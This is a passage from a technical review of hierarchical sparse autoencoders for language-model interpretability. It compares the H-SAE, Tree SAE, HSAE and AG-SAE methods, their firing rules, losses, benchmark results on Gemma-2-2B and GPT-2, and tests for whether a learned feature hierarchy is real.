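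The loss does not prevent feature hedging. In the worked example, suppose the H-SAE has one general latent. If its direction is exactly a, a sublatent can supply b when needed, so the full reconstruction is perfect. The top level alone has an average error of 0.2, which adds 0.02 to the loss. If the general latent instead has the mixed direction (2a + b)/√5, the average error at the top level is 0.1. One sublatent can then correct the reconstruction when the child is present, and another when the child is absent. The full reconstruction is again perfect, and the loss is 0.01 lower.

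The one-sublatent rule even helps the mixed solution. An active parent can always have one active sublatent, so the SAE can use it for "dog, but no particular breed" without exceeding any limit. The difference in loss is small, and nobody has measured hedging in a trained H-SAE, but the incentive to hedge is the same as in the inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE.

### Routing for meaning and routing for speed

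Most of an SAE's compute goes into scoring every latent against the activation. The H-SAE does this only for the general latents and then runs k small SAEs. One of the main designs has 16,384 general latents with 16 sublatents each, k = 32 and subspaces of four dimensions. For an activation of 2,304 numbers, the top-level encoder needs about 38 million multiplications, and the 32 small SAEs add about 0.6 million, or less than 2%. The encoder of a flat SAE with the same total number of latents, about 279,000, would need 17 times as many multiplications as the top-level encoder.

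The memory saving is smaller, because the H-SAE stores the two matrices for every general latent, including the inactive ones. In this design, these matrices make the SAE about five times as large as its top level alone. In practice, the H-SAE trained slightly faster than a TopK SAE because it doesn't need the usual auxiliary term for reviving dead latents, which takes about as much compute as the experts do.

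Other SAEs use experts only to save compute. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a separate router assigns a probability to each of several expert SAEs and sends the input to the one with the highest probability. The router adds nothing to the reconstruction, so an expert has no parent latent, and its latents don't have to share a meaning. In an H-SAE, the latent that switches on an expert also adds to the reconstruction.

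### H-SAE results on Gemma-2-2B

Muchane and colleagues trained their SAEs on Wikipedia articles, with about half of the text in English and the rest in 128 other languages. They compared H-SAEs of several sizes, with 16 or 64 sublatents per general latent, against TopK SAEs. The H-SAEs explained more of the variance and did less damage to the language model's predictions at every size.

In one comparison, an H-SAE with 64 sublatents per general latent matched a larger flat SAE while using a quarter of the compute. The paper gives the flat SAE's size as "32 top-level features", which must be a typo for 32,000, because a TopK SAE that keeps 32 latents would otherwise keep all of them on every input. Compute depends almost entirely on the number of general latents, so the H-SAE presumably had about 8,000.

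However, this H-SAE also has about 530,000 latents, counting sublatents, and more than twice as many parameters as the flat SAE. It can use 32 sublatents in addition to its 32 general latents, while the flat SAE has 32 active latents in total. The description-length formula of Ayonrinde and colleagues can correct for this. With 7 bits per activation, the flat SAE's message takes up to 32 × (7 + 15) = 704 bits per token. The H-SAE needs 32 × (7 + 13) bits for its general latents and 32 × (7 + 6) for its sublatents, or 1,056 bits in total. The flat SAE would also need 1,056 bits if it had 48 active latents instead of 32, so that would be a fairer comparison. The experiments therefore show that adding hierarchical capacity takes little compute, but they don't show that it describes activations more efficiently.

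Muchane and colleagues tested interpretability with the first-letter test from SAEBench rather than general automated scores, which they consider misleading for abstract features. The H-SAEs had less absorption than the TopK SAEs, and their absorption grew more slowly as the dictionaries became wider.

They also tested whether the SAEs learn separate latents for the same thing in different languages, such as an English full stop and a French one. They took 1,000 English passages of 16 to 48 tokens, translated them into French, Spanish and German with a language model, and recorded the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. For each pair of languages, they counted the latents that appeared in only one of the two sets, which gives a score from 0 to 16. For English and French, the average score was 8.4 for the H-SAE and 9.8 for the TopK SAE, which means the two languages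 shared an average of 3.8 latents in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the TopK SAE. For the other five pairs, the H-SAE averaged 0.7 to 0.9 more shared latents than the TopK SAE.

The gain is consistent but modest, and it has at least two possible explanations. The general latents may represent meaning more cleanly, or the H-SAE may have moved the language-specific part of a feature into sublatents, which are less likely to be among the eight strongest. Either would be a reasonable way to organise features, but the second would not mean that the SAE had less redundancy overall.

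All these comparisons use TopK SAEs as the baseline, so it is hard to tell what the firing rule contributes. A Matryoshka SAE also cuts absorption sharply compared with flat SAEs, and the H-SAE's loss includes a similar term for the general latents. A Matryoshka SAE of the same size would have been a more informative baseline.

In the examples that Muchane and colleagues show, sublatents also relate to their general latent in several ways. A latent for question words has sublatents for "what", "where" and "who", which fits a hierarchy well. A latent for the Bay Area has one for Stanford, which is there but is not a kind of Bay Area. A latent for marriage has sublatents for engagement and divorce, and a latent for airports has one for the word "airport" itself. It makes sense for each of these sublatents to fire only with its general latent, but some of the families are closer to topics than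 to the "is a" relations of WordNet.

### A tree of ordinary latents

The Tree SAE keeps ordinary latents, each with an encoder and a decoder direction in the full activation space, and arranges them in two or more layers. Each latent c stores the index of one parent, p(c), from an earlier layer. If g_c(x) is the activation that c would have without the rule, then

f_c(x) = g_c(x) if f_p(c)(x) > 0, and f_c(x) = 0 otherwise

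The parent of every first-layer latent is a root that is always active, so these latents can fire freely. A third-layer latent can have as its parent a latent in the second or first layer, or the root itself. In a chain of four latents, the last can fire only if all three above it are active.

The Tree SAE uses the Matryoshka loss with layers in place of prefixes. It sums the reconstruction errors from the first layer alone, the first two layers, and so on, so the main difference from a Matryoshka SAE is the firing rule. The Tree SAE also limits the number of active latents in each layer separately, whereas a Matryoshka SAE has one limit for the whole dictionary.

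Cao and colleagues trained two versions of the Tree SAE on GPT-2 small. The two-layer version has 6,144 latents in the first layer and 18,432 in the second, an average of three children per parent. The four-layer version has 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752 latents in its successive layers. To make the comparison with Matryoshka SAEs fair, the researchers trained the Matryoshka SAEs first, measured the average number of active latents in each prefix, and set the Tree SAE's limits on active latents in each layer to the nearest suitable whole numbers. At an L0 of 32, this gave 26 active latents in the first layer and 6 in the second.

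Because of these limits, most of the 26 active parents in the two-layer Tree SAE have no active child, whereas the H-SAE selects one child for each of its 32 active parents. On average, a latent in the Tree SAE's second layer fires about one thirteenth as often as one in its first layer.

### Moving children to other parents

Gradient descent can adjust a latent's weights but not its parent index, which is a whole number. If a child's parent rarely fires on inputs where the child would be useful, the child hardly ever fires, receives almost no gradient and cannot improve. The Tree SAE therefore moves dead children to new parents during training.

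To assign child latents to parents, Cao and colleagues give each possible parent p a capacity C_p, which represents how much room it has for children. If p has k children, each child's payoff is C_p / k. The best assignment is the one that makes the lowest payoff as high as possible. A greedy procedure finds it by placing one child at a time with whichever parent currently offers the highest payoff.

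Suppose three parents have capacities of 12, 5 and 2, and five children need places. The payoffs for each additional child are:

| Parent | Capacity | One child | Two children | Three children | Four children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | **12** | **6** | **4** | **3** |
| B | 5 | **5** | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The five highest payoffs, in bold, give A four children, B one and C none. The lowest of these is 3. Moving one child from A to B would reduce it to 2.5, and moving one to C would reduce it to 2. Some parliaments use the same arithmetic, called the D'Hondt method, to distribute seats among parties. Cao and colleagues prove that the greedy procedure always finds the best assignment by this criterion. It is also fast, because a standard data structure keeps the parents sorted by payoff.

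The procedure sets a target number of children for each parent, but it moves only dead children, assigning them to parents that are below their targets. A latent usually counts as dead if it hasn't fired for 10 million tokens. To be eligible for more children, a parent must fire at least once every 50,000 tokens, because the researchers observed that rarer latents are not worth dividing further. Reassignment happens every 3,000 training steps at first, and the interval later grows to at most 10,000 steps.

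Halfway through training, the program moves all the remaining dead latents to the root, where they have no firing rule to satisfy and behave like ordinary latents. This improves reconstruction, but it leaves some latents in the lower layers of a finished Tree SAE without a real parent, and coverage by the root gives no information about them.

### Tree SAE benchmark results

Cao and colleagues compared the Tree SAEs with TopK and Matryoshka SAEs in the same experiment as the MP-SAE.

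| Measure | Tree SAE compared with TopK | Tree SAE compared with Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting and absorption | Much lower | About the same |
| Composition | Much lower | Slightly higher |
| Reconstruction | Better | Better |
| Interpretability | Similar, slightly better at an L0 of 80 | About the same |

The firing rule therefore seems to add little protection against absorption beyond what the nested loss already gives, probably because the rule protects only a latent's assigned parent. For example, the word "short" starts with S and is an adjective of size. If the latent for "short" is a child of "adjective of size", that parent has to fire whenever the "short" latent does. But the "short" latent can still absorb the direction for "starts with S", just as in a flat SAE, and the first-letter test would count this as absorption.

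The test may also be less informative on a model as small as GPT-2 small, for the reason Karvonen and colleagues gave for Pythia-160M.

Better reconstruction is the more surprising result because the firing rule is an added constraint, but the rule also makes the encoder more flexible. A gated latent fires only when the activation is on the right side of both its own flat boundary and its parent's, so it can pick out a smaller region than an ordinary latent. Its encoder also doesn't have to learn to keep it off for the many inputs where the parent is inactive. Having a separate limit for each layer may also help. In a TopK SAE, any stronger latent can displace a weakly active specific latent, while in a Tree SAE only latents in the same layer can.

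Another part of the gain may come from the training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tree. The TopK and Matryoshka SAEs used an auxiliary term to revive dead latents anywhere in the dictionary. The Tree SAEs used it only in the first layer, because Cao and colleagues found that this improved reconstruction but left more latents dead.

The scaling experiment compared Tree and Matryoshka SAEs with about 6,000 and 49,000 latents and L0 values of 8 and 64. The small Tree SAEs did better than the small Matryoshka SAEs on splitting, absorption, composition and interpretability. At the larger sizes the two methods were roughly equal, except that the largest four-layer Tree SAE was slightly harder to interpret. An advantage that grew with size would be more encouraging, because researchers mostly want hierarchies for large dictionaries.

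The small four-layer SAEs were also less well matched than the others. The Matryoshka SAE averaged 5.25, 0.41, 0.89 and 1.45 active latents in its four groups, while the Tree SAE had 5, 1, 1 and 1. With so few active latents, rounding to whole numbers more than doubled the second layer's share.

### Do siblings divide up their parent?

The rules so far allow a parent latent's children to all fire on the same inputs. Cao and colleagues measured how often siblings are active together, and the average was below 3% in both the two-layer and four-layer Tree SAEs. They conclude that siblings represent different cases of the parent.

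The low rate of siblings firing together makes large-scale duplication unlikely, but the limits on active latents also help keep the rate low. Only 6 second-layer latents are allowed on a token, and 26 parents are active, so siblings would seldom fire together even if their meanings overlapped. A low rate also isn't always desirable. Breeds of dog exclude one another, but a dog can be both small and brown, so good latents for these two properties should often fire together.

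Among pairs where the parent was active on all of the child's inputs, the absolute cosine between the two decoder directions averaged 0.044 in the two-layer Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. Random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03. The child latents therefore contain very little of their parents' directions, as expected if they represent only the distinguishing part. This result is consistent with conditional orthogonality but not specific to it, because two unrelated latents would also have a cosine near zero.

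Cao and colleagues also plotted the activations on which a given parent's children fire, using the activations' two main axes of variation. In two of their three examples, the children's encoder directions pointed towards the matching clusters of activations. In the third, one child's direction pointed the opposite way, which they attribute to overlap between the children or to clusters that two axes can't separate. Their example trees look sensible. In one four-layer Tree SAE, a general latent separates company names from other text and then divides them further.

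### Dead latents

Cao and colleagues list the high number of dead latents, even with reassignment, as a limitation of the Tree SAE, but this seems to conflict with one of their experiments. In a four-layer Tree SAE with an L0 of 32, the hardest case, reassignment brought the share of dead latents close to zero in every layer after 40,000 steps. Without it, 8% of latents in one of the lower layers were dead.

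The difference probably comes from the auxiliary term. That experiment applied the term to all layers, both with and without reassignment, while the Tree SAEs in the main results applied it only to the first layer. On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers found that applying a weaker version of the term to every layer helped. For this model they also reserved some places at the root, which makes part of the tree flat in advance.

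Gating produces dead latents because a child can learn only from tokens on which its parent fires, whereas a latent in a flat SAE can learn from any token. A parent must fire at least once every 50,000 tokens to have children, and one that fires at that minimum rate is active only about 10,000 times in the 500 million training tokens. All its children learn from those same 10,000 tokens, and a child that needs a particular subset of them may have very few to learn from.

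This problem is smaller in the H-SAE, where well under 1% of latents are dead. Its one-sublatent rule may help, because each time a parent fires, one of its sublatents must be selected and can learn. But a sublatent can be selected often and still contribute almost nothing, so a low share of dead latents doesn't show that the sublatents are useful.

### What the two rules forbid

Both methods prevent a child from firing without its parent, but they differ in what else they rule out.

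| Case | H-SAE | Tree SAE |
|---|---|---|
| A child has two parents | Needs a separate copy under each | Not possible |
| A parent fires and its child features are all absent | One sublatent is always selected, possibly near zero | Allowed |
| Two siblings fire together | Not possible | Allowed |
| The hierarchy has more than two levels | Not possible | Allowed |
| The parent latent misses its feature | All its sublatents stay silent | All its descendants stay silent |

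Allowing each latent only one parent is restrictive, because many concepts belong to more than one category. Einstein, for example, was both a physicist and a German. An H-SAE can put a separate Einstein sublatent under each of the "physicist" and "German" latents, so it has two latents for one person, each firing only when its own parent fires. In a Tree SAE, the Einstein latent has only one parent. If that parent is "physicist", the tree does not show that Einstein was German, and the Einstein latent can absorb the "German" direction.

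The choice of parent also affects which inputs the latent covers. Suppose the Einstein latent has "physicist" as its parent, and a text mentions him only as a violinist. If the model doesn't represent "physicist" strongly there, the Einstein latent can't fire. The rule assumes that the parent feature is present whenever the child is. Every corgi is a dog by definition, but a model that represents "corgi" at a given layer may not also represent "dog" there, so this remains the working assumption described in the first section.

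Even if the assumption holds, when the encoder misses a parent, its children can't fire either. Suppose the dog latent detects 90% of dogs, and a corgi latent would detect 90% of corgis on its own. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, the gated corgi latent detects only 81% of corgis. Likewise, in a chain of four latents that would each detect 95% of their cases alone, the last detects about 81%. Training discourages these misses, because missing a parent now also removes its children's contributions to the reconstruction. But if only the k largest latents can be active, some misses are unavoidable, because a parent that is present but weak may not be among them.

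A hard rule makes specific latents riskier to use as detectors. In absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should, but a more specific latent does fire on them. Under a hard rule, when a general latent misses an input, every latent below it in the branch misses that input too.

Allowing only one sublatent per parent causes a different kind of loss in the H-SAE. The activation at one token can carry information about a whole passage, so representing a passage that compares corgis with greyhounds may need a sublatent for each breed. The H-SAE can add only one of them under its dog latent. It can represent the other breed with a second general latent, perhaps a near-duplicate of "dog", but the orthogonality penalty discourages duplicates.

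Cao and colleagues doubt that a better rule for assigning children would prevent dead latents. They suggest soft gating instead, which would presumably weaken a child when its parent is inactive rather than switch it off. Children could then learn from more inputs and still fire in some cases where the parent wrongly stays inactive. However, a child that can fire without its parent can also include the parent's direction in its own, so soft gating would bring back some of the incentive for absorption.

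## Parent links between dictionaries of different sizes

The H-SAE and the Tree SAE keep parents and children in one dictionary. Another approach trains several complete SAEs of different sizes and links each latent in a larger one to a latent in the next smaller one. This approach builds on feature splitting. If a punctuation latent in a small SAE splits into comma, period and question-mark latents in a larger one, the punctuation latent is a natural candidate for their parent. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) treats splitting as direct evidence that the language model itself has a hierarchy.

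Each parent link needs its own evidence. Latents can also multiply because they tile a continuous feature, and they can merge as well as split between sizes. Leask and colleagues found that many latents in a larger SAE have no close match in a smaller one.

### Links drawn after training

The simplest way to get links is to train an ordinary SAE and look for latents that fire together. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure*, Ye, O'Neill and colleagues (2024) did this for text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole document, and called the resulting groups feature families. The same researchers give the procedure in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They applied it to the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers.

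1. For each pair of latents, compute the share of one latent's activations on which the other is also active. This is activation coverage under another name.
2. Drop values below 0.1, then keep the strongest links that form no loops.
3. Point each link from the more frequent latent to the rarer one.
4. Read off the families, remove their parents and repeat, which reveals smaller families that overlap with the first ones.

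The families lie within a single SAE, so they don't depend on splitting, which the researchers traced separately by matching decoder directions between SAEs of different sizes. A typical family had five to seven latents. In astrophysics, children fired with their parent far more often than with each other, with a median ratio between 7 and 12 depending on the SAE. In computer science, the ratio was only between 1.2 and 3.5. The third step also makes the more common latent the parent, whatever the two latents mean.

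In a 2024 LessWrong post, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom built graphs of latents that fire on the same token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does. This measure detects parents poorly. In the earlier example, where a dog latent covers 95% of a corgi latent's activations, the Jaccard similarity is only 190/5,010, or about 0.04. The researchers chose the measure partly to discount pairs in which one latent fires on a superset of the other's tokens, as a parent does.

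Most latents were independent of one another. The rest formed clusters, some with a central hub connected to several spokes. Luo and colleagues cite these clusters as cases of abstract features linked to specialised ones, but several of the hubs are not abstract. In a weekday cluster, each of the seven spokes fires on one day. The hub looks like a second Tuesday latent when studied alone, but it fires with any of the spokes when the token has no space before it. It is a modifier, and the cluster has no latent for "day of the week". Other hubs distinguish "-ise" from "-ize" or "German" from "Germans".

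Another cluster, in Gemma-2-2B, fires on "of" in phrases about quantity. Its latents for "some of" and "all of" fire together on "most of", and their relative strengths shift gradually between "many of" and "almost all of". Clarke and colleagues interpret this as composition. They also found fewer and smaller clusters in wider SAEs, so such a graph is less useful for the large dictionaries that most need organising.

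### Training four dictionaries together

The HSAE of Luo and colleagues (a different method from the H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues) learns parent links during training. It consists of four JumpReLU SAEs with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Unlike the prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE, the four SAEs share no latents, and each one reconstructs the activation on its own with about 50 active latents. Each latent can have at most one parent, which is in the next smaller SAE. The method does not use hard gating, so a child can fire when its parent does not.

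The loss adds up the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty for all four SAEs. It then adds the following term for every parent p that has children, with a weight of 0.01:

‖f_p(x) v_p − sum over children c of f_c(x) v_c‖²

This term is zero when the parent's contribution to its SAE's reconstruction equals its children's total contribution to theirs. It increases when a child fires without its parent or the parent fires without any child.

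The program revises the links every 5,000 training steps, or about 19 times in one pass through 100 million activations in batches of 1,024. It compares encoder directions and assigns each latent to the most similar latent in the next smaller SAE. The 20% of latents whose closest matches are least similar get no parent. Using decoder directions or co-activation instead made almost no difference to the results.

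The 20% of features without a parent is a fixed quota, so it doesn't measure how many features really lack one. The other 80% would get parents even if the model had no hierarchy. Each SAE is only twice as large as the one before, so there are on average 1.6 children per possible parent. Many possible parents must therefore have one child or none, and when a parent has only one child, the extra term is smallest if that child is a copy of the parent.

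### The swap formula

Training also swaps parents for their children at random. When the program computes a smaller SAE's reconstruction, it sometimes leaves out a parent's contribution and inserts the total from its children. If the children are a poor substitute, the reconstruction error rises. Luo and colleagues print the rule as

z f_p(x) v_p + (1 − z) × (sum over children c of f_c(x) v_c)

where z is 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise. They set r to 5%. Taken literally, the formula keeps the parent 5% of the time and replaces it 95% of the time, so on an average input only two or three of the 50 active latents would make their own contribution.

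The formula is almost certainly printed the wrong way round. The paper calls r the perturbation rate and says that a high value adds too much noise. It also says that setting both r and the weight of the extra term to zero would give four independent SAEs. Under the printed formula, r = 0 would always replace every parent, making the SAEs as dependent as possible. The intended meaning is probably that a parent has a 5% chance of being replaced.

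### When the children do not add up to the parent

Both mechanisms assume that a parent equals the sum of its children. The earlier absorption example, where a occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with b on 20%, shows where this fails. Suppose the smaller SAE has a latent for a that fires on both kinds of input, and the larger SAE reconstructs everything perfectly. The table compares three possible sets of children for this parent.

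| Children linked to the parent | Average mismatch with the parent | Smaller SAE's average error after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| "a without b" and "a plus b" | 0.2 | 0 |
| "a plus b" only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A copy of a | 0 | 0.2 |

Without a swap, the smaller SAE's error is 0.2 because its only latent misses b. In the first row, which is a complete split, the children cover every case, but their sum still differs from the parent because it includes b, the detail that makes the child more specific. This difference doesn't hurt the swap, because b improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction.

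In the second row, the children do not cover every case of the parent. A dog whose breed has no latent, or whose breed the text never mentions, activates the parent and none of its children, so both numbers rise. Training could lower them by narrowing the parent until it fires only where a child does, but with a weight of 0.01 this would increase the reconstruction error far more than it reduced the mismatch. More likely, the larger SAE keeps a latent for the remaining dogs and the program links it to the parent. That restores the sum, although the category "other dogs" depends on which breeds have latents.

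Only a child that copies its parent matches it exactly, so the extra term penalizes the detail that distinguishes the two, though only slightly at the chosen weight. Suppose the input is a + b, the parent's contribution is fixed at a, and the child contributes a + tb. The value of t that minimizes the reconstruction error plus the weighted extra term is 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the weight, which gives 0.99 for ρ = 0.01 and 0.5 for ρ = 1. Luo and colleagues found that large weights reduced the variance explained.

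The sum also works only for children that are mutually exclusive. A small brown dog activates latents for both "small dog" and "brown dog", and if both contain the dog direction, their sum contains it twice. The assumption also fits poorly with the theory of Park and colleagues, in which the part specific to a child is orthogonal to its parent. A latent for only the corgi-specific part would not resemble "dog", so the HSAE would probably never link the two.

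### Comparison with separately trained SAEs

Luo and colleagues compared the HSAE with four SAEs of the same sizes, trained separately and linked afterwards by the same similarity rule. They measured activation coverage of children by parents and the reverse probability, that a child fires given its parent. They also predicted that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is, and counted the mismatches (the Hamming distance). At an L0 of about 50, the results were:

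| Model and layer | Coverage, HSAE | Coverage, separate | Hamming distance, HSAE | Hamming distance, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.752 | 0.651 | 23.2 | 34.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.769 | 0.662 | 21.3 | 36.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.800 | 0.729 | 19.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.347 | 0.309 | 28.7 | 46.4 |

The HSAE did better everywhere, as expected, because its loss penalises these mismatches almost directly. The absolute values are more informative. A child fires without its parent on 20–25% of its activations in Gemma and about 65% in Qwen3-4B. The Qwen3-4B figure is hard to reconcile with a hierarchy in which every instance of the child concept is also an instance of the parent concept, as every corgi is a dog. Even high coverage would not establish that relationship. Cao and colleagues give an example from their Tree SAE in which a child fired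 only where its supposed parent was weakly active, on inputs unrelated to the parent's concept.

Removing or changing parts of the method at layer 13 shows that the extra term matters most. Without it, the Hamming distance rose from 21.3 for the full HSAE to 29.7, compared with 22.2 without swapping. Fixing the links early in training gave 24.2, and forcing every latent to have a parent gave 24.0. Limiting each parent to two children gave 22.8. Luo and colleagues conclude from this that concepts naturally divide into more than two parts, but a difference of 1.5 on one layer is weak evidence for that.

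To test whether the linked latents were related in meaning, they showed a language model, Qwen3-Max, text that activated each latent in 5,000 linked pairs and asked whether one concept was a more specific version of the other. The model answered yes more often for pairs from the HSAE than for pairs from the separate SAEs. The test didn't check which latent was the parent, so a link in the wrong direction could pass.

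The published trees look reasonable. A general latent for time divides into daily and longer timescales, and the daily one divides again into latents for "today" and "tonight", for the word "day", and for parts of the day. Luo and colleagues also plotted the activations that trigger sibling latents and found that they lie close together, away from those that trigger an unrelated latent. This is weaker evidence, because the program grouped those siblings by the similarity of their encoder directions, and latents with similar encoders fire on similar activations.

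### Benchmark scores

Each of the four SAEs can also be scored as an ordinary SAE. On SAEBench, the HSAE's explained variance was within 0.002 of the separate SAEs' at every size. The table gives three of the other measures, with the HSAE's score first. Higher is better for all of them, including absorption.

| Dictionary size | Absorption | RAVEL | Spurious correlation removal |
|---|---|---|---|
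| 2,048 | 0.983 / 0.988 | 0.521 / 0.539 | 0.272 / 0.245 |
| 4,096 | 0.981 / 0.974 | 0.582 / 0.609 | 0.286 / 0.302 |
| 8,192 | 0.951 / 0.901 | 0.627 / 0.627 | 0.314 / 0.320 |
| 16,384 | 0.922 / 0.844 | 0.654 / 0.661 | 0.324 / 0.338 |

RAVEL tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity but not the others, and spurious correlation removal tests whether it can erase an unwanted cue from a classifier. The separate SAEs match or beat the linked ones on RAVEL at every size, and beat them on spurious correlation removal at three of the four sizes. The gaps are small, but there is no evidence here that linking latents makes interventions more precise.

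The exception is absorption, which the HSAE halves at 16,384 latents, from 0.156 to 0.078. Luo and colleagues compare this effect to that of Matryoshka SAEs, though they did not design the method to reduce absorption. A more specific possible explanation is that the extra term and the swaps both penalise cases where a parent fires but none of its children do. Absorption can cause this. The smallest SAEs have little absorption, so a "starts with S" latent in one of them fires on nearly all such words, including "short". If the corresponding latent in the next SAE does not fire on "short", and the latent that absorbed it has a different parent, such as "adjective of size", then the "starts with S" parent fires without any of its children. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the improvement.

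### An outside test and the case for several parents

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, retested the HSAE on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B alongside their own method, the adaptive graph SAE (AG-SAE). They ran three checks on data not used to form the links. The first measured whether a link still predicted activity, and the second measured whether the child improved the reconstruction beyond what its parents gave. In the third, a language model judged the link's meaning without knowing which method had produced the link.

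| Links with one parent | Predictive | Child adds something | Judged meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 99.8% | 97.0% | 76.9% |
| HSAE | 92.9% | 92.1% | 56.9% |
| Ordinary SAEs, linked afterwards | 71.5% | 75.5% | 69.1% |
| Tree SAE | 24.6% | 24.1% | 23.3% |

The second column suggests that few of the HSAE's children are mere copies. But its links made sense to the judge less often than links drawn after training, the reverse of what Luo and colleagues reported. The two studies used different baselines: Luo and colleagues gave a parent to 80% of latents by similarity alone, while Shen and colleagues applied the AG-SAE's stricter search to ordinary SAEs. Shen and colleagues' versions of the older methods may also differ from the originals (the baselines used BatchTopK, for example). Still, the results suggest that being selective about links matters at least as much for making them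 meaningful as learning them during training. The AG-SAE gave parents to only 23% of its active latents, while the HSAE's quota gives one to about 75% of all its latents.

The AG-SAE reverses the HSAE's assumption. It tests whether a child's contribution resembles the sum of its parents' contributions, and it allows a child to have no parent, one or several. It compares whole sets of parents, so a pair must match the child better than either parent alone and better than other pairs. Shen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. The AG-SAE identified every parent set correctly. The HSAE recovered 23 of the 24 features but found the correct parent for only two of the eight features with one parent, and its design doesn't allow a child to have two parents.

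The depth of these hierarchies is also uncertain. The HSAE always has four levels, which Luo and colleagues list as a limitation, while the longest chain in the AG-SAE's graph had nine. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found that nearly every method produced hierarchies of only two levels in SAEs trained on the image-and-text model CLIP.

Allowing several parents brings back the problem of compound features. In the main example from Shen and colleagues, a latent for appellants in lawsuits has three parents: one for appeals courts and their language, one for forms of the word "appeal", and one for parties to a case. The child is active on 484 tokens and all three parents are active together on 448, with 442 tokens in common. The child therefore behaves almost exactly like a combination of its parents, as "red square" does for "red" and "square". Adding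 it to its parents reduces the reconstruction error by about 6% of the activation's squared length, so it isn't entirely redundant, but one could as easily call it a compound of its parents as their child.

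## Testing whether a learned hierarchy is real

Some results, such as a Tree SAE's perfect activation coverage or the fixed share of latents with parents in Luo and colleagues' HSAE, would look the same even if the language model had no hierarchy. A test is informative only if a hierarchy imposed by the SAE could fail it.

A hierarchy can also exist in the text without existing in the model. Suppose an SAE has one latent that detects dogs perfectly and another that detects corgis perfectly. The dog latent fires wherever the corgi latent does, because every corgi is a dog. This could happen even if the model stored "corgi" in a direction unrelated to "dog", since the dog latent's encoder could respond to both directions. Most tests check only part of the stronger claim, which is that the activation for a corgi contains the "dog" direction and that later layers use it as they do for other dogs.

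### When activation coverage misleads

Cao and colleagues describe two cases in which high coverage picked out a false parent. In the first, the false parent was the latent mentioned earlier that fires on 20% of tokens and has no clear meaning. Its decoder direction lies close to the main axis along which the activations vary.

If two latents fire independently, the fraction of one's activations that the other covers equals the other's overall frequency. This latent fires on about 20% of tokens, so it would cover about 20% of an unrelated latent's activations by chance. Its coverage was much higher because latents do not fire independently. Suppose nouns make up 25% of tokens, and a dense latent fires on 80% of nouns and on nothing else. It fires on 20% of all tokens, but it covers about 80% of the activations of any latent for a particular kind of noun, such as dogs, taxes or rivers.

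Dividing coverage by the parent's frequency would expose parents that cover a child's activations only because they fire often. A latent that fires on 20% of tokens can reach at most 5 times the chance level, while one that fires on 0.5% of tokens and covers 95% of a child's activations reaches 190 times that level.

This correction would not catch the second case. In a two-layer Tree SAE, a latent fired mainly on expressions of time, such as weekdays, "today" and "morning". Three other latents qualified as its children by coverage. Two fired on more specific expressions of time, but the third fired on "Republican", "Democrat" and similar words. The time latent was only weakly active on those words, but coverage counts any activation above zero, so the pair scored perfectly and no coverage threshold would have excluded it.

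Bussmann and colleagues instead gave weak activations less weight when they built their trees, by comparing the strengths of the two latents relative to their maximum values. But when Cao and colleagues compared four versions of the score on Tree SAEs, they found the fewest valid pairs with this version and the most with the simple on-or-off version. Perhaps true parents are also weakly active on many of their children's inputs, as they would be under partial absorption.

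### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues therefore add a requirement on directions. If d_p and d_c are the decoder directions of the parent and child latents, and d* is the direction of the child's concept in the model, all of length 1, the reconstruction score is

S = min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

A high score means that both latents help to reconstruct the child's concept. The researchers estimate d* using the weights of a linear probe trained to distinguish the tokens on which the child latent fires from all other tokens.

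In the earlier example, a is the parent direction and b is the part specific to the child, so d* = (a + b)/√2. The table shows the score for several pairs of latents.

| Pair | Parent's cosine with d* | Child's cosine with d* | Score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent a, child b | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Parent a with absorption, child (a + b)/√2 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Unrelated latent that is always active, child (a + b)/√2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
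| Two copies of (a + b)/√2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third rows show why a pair has to meet both conditions. Absorption leaves the reconstruction score unchanged but reduces coverage to zero, while an unrelated dense latent has perfect coverage and a score of zero. Cao and colleagues also found a real case where comparing directions alone would have given the wrong parent. For a latent that fired on "Monday", the probe was more similar to a latent for "Mon" and "Poly", which they interpret as a latent for numerical prefixes, than to the time latent. Coverage rules out the prefix latent as a parent.

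The last row shows a weakness in the score, which is highest for duplicates. For two orthogonal latents, the score cannot exceed 0.71, and it falls if one part is much stronger than the other. With a child-specific part three times as strong as the parent, the cosines are 0.32 and 0.95, so the score is 0.32. The two conditions also cannot distinguish a parent from a component of a compound. If an SAE has latents for "red" and "red square" and both fire on red squares, their coverage is 1 and their score is 0.71.

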